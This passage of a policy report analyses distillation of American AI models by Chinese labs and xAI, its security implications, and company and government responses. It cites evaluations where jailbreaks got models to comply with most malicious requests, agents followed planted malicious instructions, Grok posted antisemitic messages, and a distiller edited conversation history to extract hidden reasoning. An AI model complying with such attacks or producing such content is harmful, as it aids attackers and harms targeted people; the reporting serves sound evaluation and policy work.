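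The dates don't fit well with the idea that the Chinese labs narrowed the gap by distilling. Most of the narrowing on Epoch's index happened before January 2025, while the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. The gap then tripled during 2025, as more labs allegedly joined in. The Next Web reports that the agencies date Moonshot's campaign from the middle of that year, and Alibaba's and StepFun's from towards the end.

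Changes in the gap are weak evidence of whether distillation helped the Chinese labs or held them back. American labs were improving too, and the index jumps when somebody releases a strong model, so the gap was bound to look small just after R1.

Computing power is a rival explanation. Epoch guesses that the Chinese labs' disadvantage in capability has stayed roughly constant because their overall disadvantage in computing has too. Lambert adds that Chinese labs treat benchmarks differently, which makes their models look slightly closer to the American ones than they are.

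CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and do worse on abstract puzzles. We would expect this pattern if Chinese labs had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if labs with few chips had concentrated on the skills that customers pay for. Comparing results on separate tests therefore doesn't settle how much of a lab's lead distillation transfers.

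Watching what happens to a lab after it loses access would be more informative. If its models fell further behind and stayed there, the lab had probably depended on distillation. Michael Kratsios of the White House argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios. Interconnected predicts that losing access would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have valuable data of their own. The accused labs seem to have kept finding ways to get access so far, so nobody has been able to test either prediction.

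### What xAI's case adds

A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to explain xAI's distillation, although American officials and analysts often explain Chinese distillation that way. They reason that a lab that can't buy enough chips can pay for the outputs of another lab's model instead. But xAI has built one of the world's largest AI data centres, in Memphis, and Epoch AI thinks its Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

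If xAI distilled OpenAI's models while it had so many chips, distillation is useful alongside computing power, not only as a substitute for it. One possible reason is that a rival's answers can raise a model's success rate from almost zero, but the lab then needs a great many attempts in reinforcement learning to make the skill reliable. A company with more chips than a Chinese lab can run more of those attempts, so it may gain more from the same answers. Lambert made a related point in February when he called distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone".

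The inference would be weaker if xAI distilled OpenAI's models in 2023, when it had far less computing power, or used them only to filter data.

xAI is also weak evidence for the claim that distillation gives away a lab's lead. It had a huge amount of computing power and at least some use of OpenAI's models, yet Musk still placed it behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Perhaps it distilled very little. But if it distilled a lot, even the combination was not enough to catch up.

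The admission does suggest that American labs' advantages leak to other American labs, sometimes by way of China. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia, reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. This was lawful because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly. The security agencies say that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If any ability K2 gained from that data carried over to K2.5, some of it may have reached Inkling.

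The agencies say DeepSeek distilled xAI's Grok 4. If Grok 4 had learned from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek could also have acquired some of those models' abilities through Grok, without prompting them.

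## Whether distillation by Chinese labs threatens American security

Even if distillation gives Chinese labs only a modest gain, it could still endanger the United States if the gain reaches the wrong people. Just Security and CNAS both argue that it does. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese labs can buy, and distillation lets the labs recover part of what they lose.
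2. The student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop a model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack.
3. The student's abilities reach the Chinese military and intelligence services.
4. Chinese labs release many of their models with open weights, so the abilities also reach criminals and other governments.
5. The US government should therefore try to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, however American companies treat one another.

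### Getting round the chip controls

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. Just Security quotes him and cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

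Distillation doesn't break the export rules, because the lab receives text rather than chips, but critics complain that it makes the rules less effective. CNAS says that distillation lets Chinese labs gain more from each round of training, and that American data centres generate the training examples, which leaves the labs' own chips free for other uses.

The computing saved on writing examples is probably small. A model does roughly 2 calculations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, and training takes roughly 6. Take the highest estimate of Alibaba's alleged traffic, 720 billion tokens, and suppose that Claude uses 100 billion parameters at a time (Anthropic doesn't publish the number). Compared with the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3, which used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, the work done on American servers comes to

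$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11} \times 7.2 \times 10^{11}}{6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 1.48 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. If Claude were five times larger, it would be about a fifth.

The larger gains from each round of training matter more. Epoch AI guessed that distillation might cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold. But the lab would still need chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers. AsiaOne likewise reports that distillation could undercut the chip controls but can't eliminate the need for advanced computing power.

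Chinese labs also have more direct ways round the controls. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the fastest that Nvidia makes. Other labs have rented American chips through cloud companies in third countries, or carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. In January the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, although in November it announced new restrictions. The claim about chips is probably true, but distillation is only one of several gaps in the controls, and it is hard to say it is the largest.

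### Do the teacher's safeguards survive?

Kratsios wrote in his April memo that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). This is misleading, because the student model starts with its own lab's parameters and has none of the teacher model's safeguards to strip. It learns whatever is in the answers the lab collected. If the lab asks only about programming, the answers will contain few refusals, and the student will learn to program without learning when to refuse.

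A student model can learn refusals if the lab includes them in the training data. The 2023 screenshot in which Grok declined a request by citing OpenAI's policy may be an accidental example. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected Claude's safe answers to politically sensitive questions, which suggests that a lab can copy the restrictions it wants and leave out the rest. American companies also run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which a lab doesn't get by collecting answers.

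Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that safety-trained models complied with more harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and answers. One of their datasets was Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that models distilled from R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they had started as. But a developer can repeat the safety training after distillation, so neither result means that a distilled model must be unsafe.

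The US government's tests show that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 with a common jailbreaking technique. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1, which carry out tasks with software tools, were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

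These figures don't show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek may simply have spent less on safety training, and a later test supports that explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though many more than American ones. It also seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models. The security agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of distilling American models, so the difference between the two labs' safeguards presumably comes from what each lab did afterwards.

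CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. An attacker would use an open-weight model the same way, so the comparison is a fair measure of danger. It is less useful for finding out what a distilled model inherits from its teacher, because some of the American models' advantage came from the filters.

GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Exploits are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was no stricter. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together, its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

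A weaker version of Kratsios's claim about safeguards is therefore true. Distillation can give a lab a dangerous ability without the American company's safeguards, and the lab then decides whether to build its own.

### What reaches the Chinese military

There is good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, which documented dozens of People's Liberation Army (PLA) procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, which analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related PLA contracts and found that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" creates regular pathways from commercial labs to the armed forces. CNAS adds that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered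 by DeepSeek.

According to SCSP, there is documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Yet those last two labs account for about 99% of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba fits the military argument better because it involves the largest alleged campaign and a lab whose models the state is known to use.

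A procurement contract still doesn't show that distillation helped the PLA. The model would have to have gained some ability from an American model, and the PLA would have to be using that ability. An army could buy a DeepSeek system to sort paperwork, which may not depend on anything distilled from an American model. SCSP acknowledges this gap, saying that its diagram, which leads from an American API through a Chinese model to state systems, is not a traced chain for every model.

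*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) offers more direct evidence from dozens of Chinese papers. In one, members of a PLA unit described distilling OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising a Reuters report, identifies the unit as Unit 96941 and says its model was for sensitive code on Chinese military networks. SiliconANGLE calls the unit the PLA's main cyberwarfare group, whereas Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles.

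Whichever unit it was, this is the clearest public case of the Chinese military benefiting from distillation. But no Chinese AI company was involved, so action against DeepSeek or Moonshot would not have prevented it. GPT-3.5 was old and fairly weak by the time the paper came out in 2025, and the unit could have downloaded a better model. Cheung cautions that Chinese military papers appear a year or two after the work is done, so newer and more serious projects may exist.

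Some of Cheung's other examples are less convincing. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to conceal a model's origins, but its title indicates that it is about a backdoor attack on federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and an attacker tampers with a contribution. Hiding the tampering is a different problem from hiding that a model learned from ChatGPT. Most of the policing and surveillance projects in the review distilled Chinese models rather than American ones, though some of those Chinese models may have learned from American models. In one exception, researchers at the North University of China used Claude to train a classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media. Overall, Cheung considers distilling Western models important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

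The PLA could also use American open-weight models, and has done so. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Anyone can now download OpenAI's gpt-oss as well.

This objection would be stronger if the American open models were as good as the Chinese ones. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. The PLA therefore probably does gain from having Chinese models to choose from. How much distillation contributes to that gain is as uncertain as how much it contributes to the models generally.

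### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. The House Homeland Security Committee says users can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It cites a recent example from South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

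The attack is evidence that open-weight models can do harm, but not that the abilities involved came from Claude or ChatGPT. It is also hard to tell whether GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that worries American officials most, got its abilities from them.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay doesn't seem to have been enough, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

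Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Z.ai offers an explanation other than distillation for GLM-5.3's abilities. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments.

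Z.ai has an obvious reason to credit its own training, and a lab can use an American model in that training to build practice environments or grade the results. But if Z.ai is even mostly right, ending distillation completely would not have prevented its most dangerous improvement.

This supports the objection that the danger comes from a model's capability, however the lab acquired it. If a hacker attacks a bank with GLM-5.3, the bank is in the same danger whether or not Z.ai trained the model honestly. In a second report, published ten days after the one on distillation, CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones.

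The best reason to worry about distillation in particular is probably that it could leave defenders less time to fix their software before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar, according to Fasano and colleagues. If distillation brings a comparable open-weight model forward by two months, defenders lose two months of their head start. They can use the open model too, as Fasano and colleagues accept, but a bank needs time to repair a flaw after finding it.

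Open-weight models seem to be catching up with the best closed models on cyber tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These figures don't separate the effect of distillation from that of better engineering.

### Can a poor copy still be a threat?

Kratsios said distilled models appear to match American ones only on selected benchmarks. Yet the security agencies say Chinese labs use distillation to try to catch up with American models, and others in Washington warn about its military use. If the copies are as poor as Kratsios suggests, it isn't obvious why they are dangerous.

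A test of DeepSeek V4 Pro supports what Kratsios said about benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which chose its tests before seeing any results, put it about eight months behind. The gap was much wider on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported (the first three in the table).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
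|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 39 |
| Translating software into another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% | 3 |

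Distillation isn't the only possible explanation, since DeepSeek may have trained for the popular tests in some other way.

A model eight months behind can still be useful to an army. The PLA unit that distilled GPT-3.5 wanted summaries of code, which a model can write well even if it is poor at abstract puzzles. An attacker with a weakly protected target doesn't need the best model either. UK AISI and CAISI found that in 41 attempts, Kimi K3 built no exploit that could run whatever code the attacker wanted, while the best models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. But in one of ten attempts, it completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the leading American models succeeded more often.

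Kratsios and those who warn about military use can both be right, provided that neither overstates the case. Distillation can narrow the gap between Chinese and American models without closing it, and it can help the PLA with some tasks without giving it a model as good as Claude. It is harder to believe both that distilled models' resemblance to the originals is mostly superficial and that distillation is the main reason Chinese labs are catching up, because a superficial resemblance would mean they have caught up less than it appears.

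The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest cyber tasks. This is plausible because American companies try to stop their models from developing exploits for customers, so a distiller would collect few good examples. If so, distillation is a poor way to acquire the ability that security officials fear most, though it could still supply the programming skill that developing exploits requires. But analysts should be careful about using distillation to explain both why Chinese models are close to American ones and why they trail them, because an explanation that flexible is almost impossible to test without the labs' training data.

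Chinese commentators such as Liu Wei think Washington confuses commerce with security, and Fudan University describes the campaign against distillation as "a new round of technology controls". They have some grounds for this. In his memo, Kratsios objects to cheap rival products as well as missing safeguards, and the NSA, CISA and FBI complain that distillation saves Chinese companies time and money. Those are commercial harms, although they could weaken American security indirectly if American labs had less to spend on research. Their criticism doesn't address the evidence about PLA contracts, which would be a security concern even if no American company lost a customer.

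### Applying the argument to xAI

The argument about chips doesn't apply to xAI, because export controls don't stop an American company from buying Nvidia's best chips in the United States. The argument about the Chinese military doesn't apply either. xAI provides Grok to the American military under a contract worth up to $200 million, which the Defense Department awarded in July 2025. If Grok learned something useful from OpenAI's models, the Pentagon may have benefited.

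The argument about open weights also applies partly to xAI. It released the parameters of Grok 2, which is now too old for the release to matter much, and Musk testified that it would do the same with advanced versions of Grok. If it does, the PLA and criminals will be able to download whatever Grok learned from OpenAI, just as they can download Kimi K3.

The argument about safeguards could apply to xAI as well, since a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's filters, wherever it is trained. But there is little independent evidence for a comparison. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026 used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to represent the United States, so the 8% figure for American models doesn't cover Grok. In August 2025 xAI reported that, in its own tests, Grok 4 refused almost all clearly harmful requests, even when testers tried to jailbreak it.

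Grok's public record is worse. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. xAI blamed a change to the code that fed instructions and other users' posts to the chatbot, and said the underlying model was not at fault. In early 2026 regulators in several countries investigated xAI after users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. That failure involved an image tool and xAI's limits on it.

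Neither episode seems related to distillation. OpenAI's models would normally have refused to write the July posts, so training on their answers would more likely have made Grok cautious. Both episodes support the conclusion drawn from the Chinese models that safeguards depend mainly on what a developer chooses to add.

Much of the security case against the Chinese labs therefore still holds after Musk's admission, but only because of who the labs are and whom their models serve. A government can reasonably care about this, though it has little to do with theft. If OpenAI sold Alibaba a licence to train Qwen on ChatGPT's answers, there would be no theft, yet Alibaba would save just as much computing power and the PLA could use the resulting model in the same way. Conversely, xAI may have taken OpenAI's answers without permission and without harming American security.

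The concerns about safeguards and open weights apply to models from any country, whether or not they were distilled. Another article in Just Security proposes testing models for weaknesses such as jailbreaking and hijacking, and treating any model that meets the standard as safe, whether it is American or foreign. According to the article, no Chinese model would come close to passing. The same test would apply to Grok, and it wouldn't matter which other models' answers a model had been trained on.

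## How companies and governments have responded, and to whom the responses apply

The measures the US government has taken and proposed against distillation broadly target Chinese labs and spare American ones, which is consistent with the Chinese Commerce Ministry's claim of a double standard. The companies' own measures do not follow this pattern.

### Cutting off rivals

The simplest defence is to close a distiller's account, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do to any customer that breaks their terms. Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic and has tightened identity checks on the kinds of account that distillers abuse most, according to Just Security. Account bans don't work well against relay services, which replaced their closed accounts within hours, but a company that uses its own name is much easier to shut out.

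Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in direct breach of its terms. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models at programming, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, nearly the same defence that Musk later gave in court. Anthropic partly accepted OpenAI's argument and said it would still give the company access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

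xAI lost access in January 2026. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, reportedly told staff that Claude had stopped working in Cursor, a programming tool, and that Cursor had described this as a policy Anthropic was applying to all its major competitors. By that account, xAI's engineers were using Claude to write software, and the reports that they had also trained models on its answers came later.

Anthropic cut off both American competitors, although the public evidence that they had distilled its models was weaker than the evidence it published against the Chinese labs. However, it bars Chinese companies whether or not they distil anything. OpenAI's response is harder to judge because there is no public sign that it closed any xAI accounts after Musk testified.

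### Making the answers harder to learn from

A lab can also make its models' answers less useful to a distiller. OpenAI mostly hides its models' reasoning traces, and Anthropic strengthened its protections in October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted customers' ability to edit the history of a conversation with Claude. API customers normally send the whole conversation back with each request, so a distiller could rewrite Claude's earlier turns to get it to reveal more of its reasoning.

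Judging by Jiang's experiment, hiding a model's reasoning probably hurts distillers a lot. But the measure affects every customer, American or Chinese, and can make it harder for honest developers to find out why a model made a mistake.

In September, the American security agencies recommended a more selective defence, to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tests one way of doing this, meant to keep the teacher model's answers correct but in a style that a student model would learn badly from.

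At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, *x*. Ngo and Chattopadhyay had the teacher answer 200 problems normally and then in an unhelpful style, averaged the difference between the two sets of numbers, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, *v*. When a suspected distiller sends a prompt, the software pushes the model in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \, \lVert x \rVert \, v$$

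Here α sets the strength of the push, and multiplying by the length of *x* keeps the push in proportion to *x*. The four styles were thinking aloud, digressing into an irrelevant problem, following a wrong path before correcting it, and writing in dense jargon. The software switches styles between requests, so the distiller can't easily learn to filter out any one of them.

The teacher model was Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, three smaller student models scored about 9% to 11% lower after training on the altered answers, and the strongest student scored only 6% or 7% lower. A distiller would notice these drops, but they would not severely weaken the student models.

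Distillers can also undo the alterations. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a stronger model, Alibaba's freely available Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rewrite the altered answers in plain prose, student models learned from them easily again, and sometimes better than before. The defence also depends on catching most of the distiller's requests. It had a pronounced effect only when at least 75% of the training answers were altered, and made little difference at 50% or below. Catching that many is hard when a distiller can spread its requests over many fake accounts, as Alibaba allegedly did.

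Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure the harm to honest customers whom the detector flags by mistake. These customers would usually still get correct answers, but the answers could be long and full of digressions, which would cost API customers more because they pay by the token. Even a good detector could flag many honest customers. For example, a provider with 10 million honest customers and 24,000 fraudulent accounts would give odd answers to 10,000 honest customers if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them. Toner told senators that many measures against distillation would probably catch legitimate activity too.

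Some evidence suggests that the companies' defences are working. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

This is the closest so far to a test of what happens when a Chinese lab loses access to American models. It suggests that Z.AI relied on distillation enough for the loss to delay its work. But the account comes from one anonymous source, who gave distillation as only part of the explanation, and large models are often late for other reasons. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and says it performs as well as models about three or four times its size. A delay of a few months would fit Toner's view of distillation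 as a boost better than the agencies' view of it as "the core".

### Sharing warnings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum in 2026. A relay service that spreads its requests over several providers may look harmless to each of them, but the companies are more likely to notice the pattern if they share information.

Toner says the companies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but their lawyers have advised them to limit what they share in case it breaks antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to state in guidance that they may coordinate against distillation and other security threats.

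The antitrust problem would be worse if the distiller were American. When three leading labs warn one another about a network of fake accounts, they are defending themselves against fraud. But if they shared information about xAI and then all cut off its access, xAI could argue that its largest competitors had organised a boycott. Antitrust law therefore gives the companies a reason to share information about hidden Chinese accounts but deal with American rivals separately.

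xAI was not one of the Forum's founders, nor did it join with Amazon and Meta in 2024, and press reports of the sharing name only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI could use the help, since the security agencies say that Chinese labs distilled Grok too. But the other companies might hesitate to explain how they detect distillation to a competitor whose chief executive has admitted to doing it.

### What the US government has offered

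Michael Kratsios of the White House promised in his April memo to share information about distillation with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for dealing with it, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the perpetrators to account. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and sent Beijing a formal protest. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought these steps were reasonable but would not stop the Chinese labs. He was disappointed that Kratsios had not mentioned stronger chip controls, perhaps because Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, within weeks.

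In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies alter answers and look for unusual behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended comparing activity across model providers, cloud companies and resellers.

Kratsios and the agencies direct these measures at foreign distillers, but much of the help also works against domestic ones. Software can flag an account that runs at full capacity from its first day, regardless of where the customer is. OpenAI could use the same methods to detect distillation by xAI.

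### Penalties for foreigners only

Of the bills that propose penalties, the one that has advanced furthest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April. It would have officials identify companies that carry out a "model extraction attack", publish their names, and consider them for export restrictions and sanctions.

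As introduced, the bill defines such an attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, to train or improve another model, in any of three ways:

- getting round access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop or train another model

The third item does not require a fake account or disguise. If an xAI engineer opened an ordinary OpenAI account and used the model's answers to train Grok, xAI's conduct would probably meet the definition. But officials could not put xAI on the list, because the bill limits the list to "entities of concern", which must be foreign.

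The bill counts any foreigner who carries out an attack on an American company's model as an entity of concern, not only Chinese ones. A French lab that distilled ChatGPT would qualify. On a literal reading, a Canadian university that repeated the Stanford experiment with 1,000 of Gemini's answers might also qualify, if Google's terms forbade it. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

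Defenders of the bill can argue that Americans don't need to be on the list because it is easier to win compensation in court from xAI than from DeepSeek. That is a good reason for different remedies, but courts may well refuse to enforce a term that bans training competing models, for the reasons Henderson and Lemley give. Under the bill, a foreign company could have its assets frozen for breaking a term that an American court would not enforce against xAI. The Commerce Ministry's complaint is strongest on this point, and would be weaker if Congress limited the definition to fraud and bypassing access controls.

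The bill is milder than its title suggests. It allows the president to impose sanctions but doesn't require them. Officials have 180 days to finish an assessment and must vote on export restrictions within 210 days of the bill becoming law, but the vote has to cover only attacks that happen after the assessment. If they used all the time allowed, it would cover about a month of new activity and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill.

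| Measure | Whom it could penalise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| House bill on model theft | Foreign companies and people | Passed by committee in April, but not law by mid-November |
| Senate BLADE Act | Foreign companies and people | Introduced on 5 August |
| Bill for federal guidance on distillation | Nobody | Announced in October |
| Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies | Foreign companies and people | Nobody listed for distillation by mid-October; November's additions concerned chips |

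The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first of these bills 43–0 (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*), but Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The Senate's version has sponsors from both parties and would authorise export controls and financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The October proposal would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

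Congress has found it easier to agree on hardware. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. All three concern chips or the machines that make them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

According to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in May 2025 that it should make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. Such a law would apply equally to xAI and DeepSeek, but it would also expose academics to prosecution for something most of the field tolerates.

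### The sanctions ladder

Just Security's March article proposes that the government use its existing powers, rather than wait for Congress, to raise the pressure on the labs in three phases. The government would also spell out what the labs must do to have each penalty lifted.

| Phase | Targets | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Put them on the Entity List, and normally refuse licences to export to them |
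| 2 | The labs' suppliers, staff and relay services | Declare a national emergency, stop American cloud companies from renting the labs computing power for training, and freeze the assets of individuals and relay operators involved |
| 3 | The labs, their subsidiaries and foreign companies that help them | Freeze the labs' assets, ban Americans from dealing with them, and threaten foreign cloud companies with the same treatment |

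During the second phase, the government would also restrict American investment in the labs and seek to have the Defense Department label them Chinese military companies. To have the penalties lifted, the labs might have to stop distilling and dismantle their networks of fake accounts, in a way the United States could verify.

The article favors going slowly because a government that starts with its harshest penalty has no stronger one left to threaten. It also acknowledges that the first phase has gaps, because listed companies can rent chips abroad and have created new subsidiaries within weeks.

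Z.AI's record suggests the first phase would not be enough by itself. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, yet the security agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. This isn't a fair test of deterrence, because the listing had nothing to do with distillation and Z.AI could not have got off the list by stopping. But a lab has more reason to distil if it can't buy American chips.

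Just Security names two main risks. The first is disruption, mostly in the later phases, to companies and governments that already use Chinese models. The second is retaliation, most likely through restrictions on critical minerals. China has already imposed such restrictions, and the United States has little capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths.

The US government has not publicly taken any steps over distillation. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

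In November the Commerce Department added seven companies in South-East Asia, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to its Entity List (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). The department cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips, without stating that they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A separate rule, in force since 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, The Business Times reported.

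The chip rules could thus do much of the damage the sanctions ladder is meant to do. But they give the labs no reason to stop distilling, because a lab that stopped would face the same restrictions.

### Talks with Beijing

The July meeting in Chengdu, which AsiaOne described, is the only known time American and Chinese regulators have discussed distillation in detail. The Chinese offer to act where distillation amounted to theft means little while neither country's law clearly treats it as theft. American officials might achieve more by asking for action against fake accounts and the relay services that sell them, since Beijing could agree to that without giving up its defence of distillation.

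By September China was threatening retaliation. The day after the agencies' advisory, China's Commerce Ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, Chen and Li reported. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but public accounts don't indicate that they discussed distillation. Trump said they had talked about AI, trade and oil, but Beijing's summary didn't mention even chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called the American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that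 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he isn't reported to have mentioned how the Chinese labs train them.

Trump and Xi may have raised distillation privately. But both governments wanted to preserve a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought farm trade was a much easier place to start than AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

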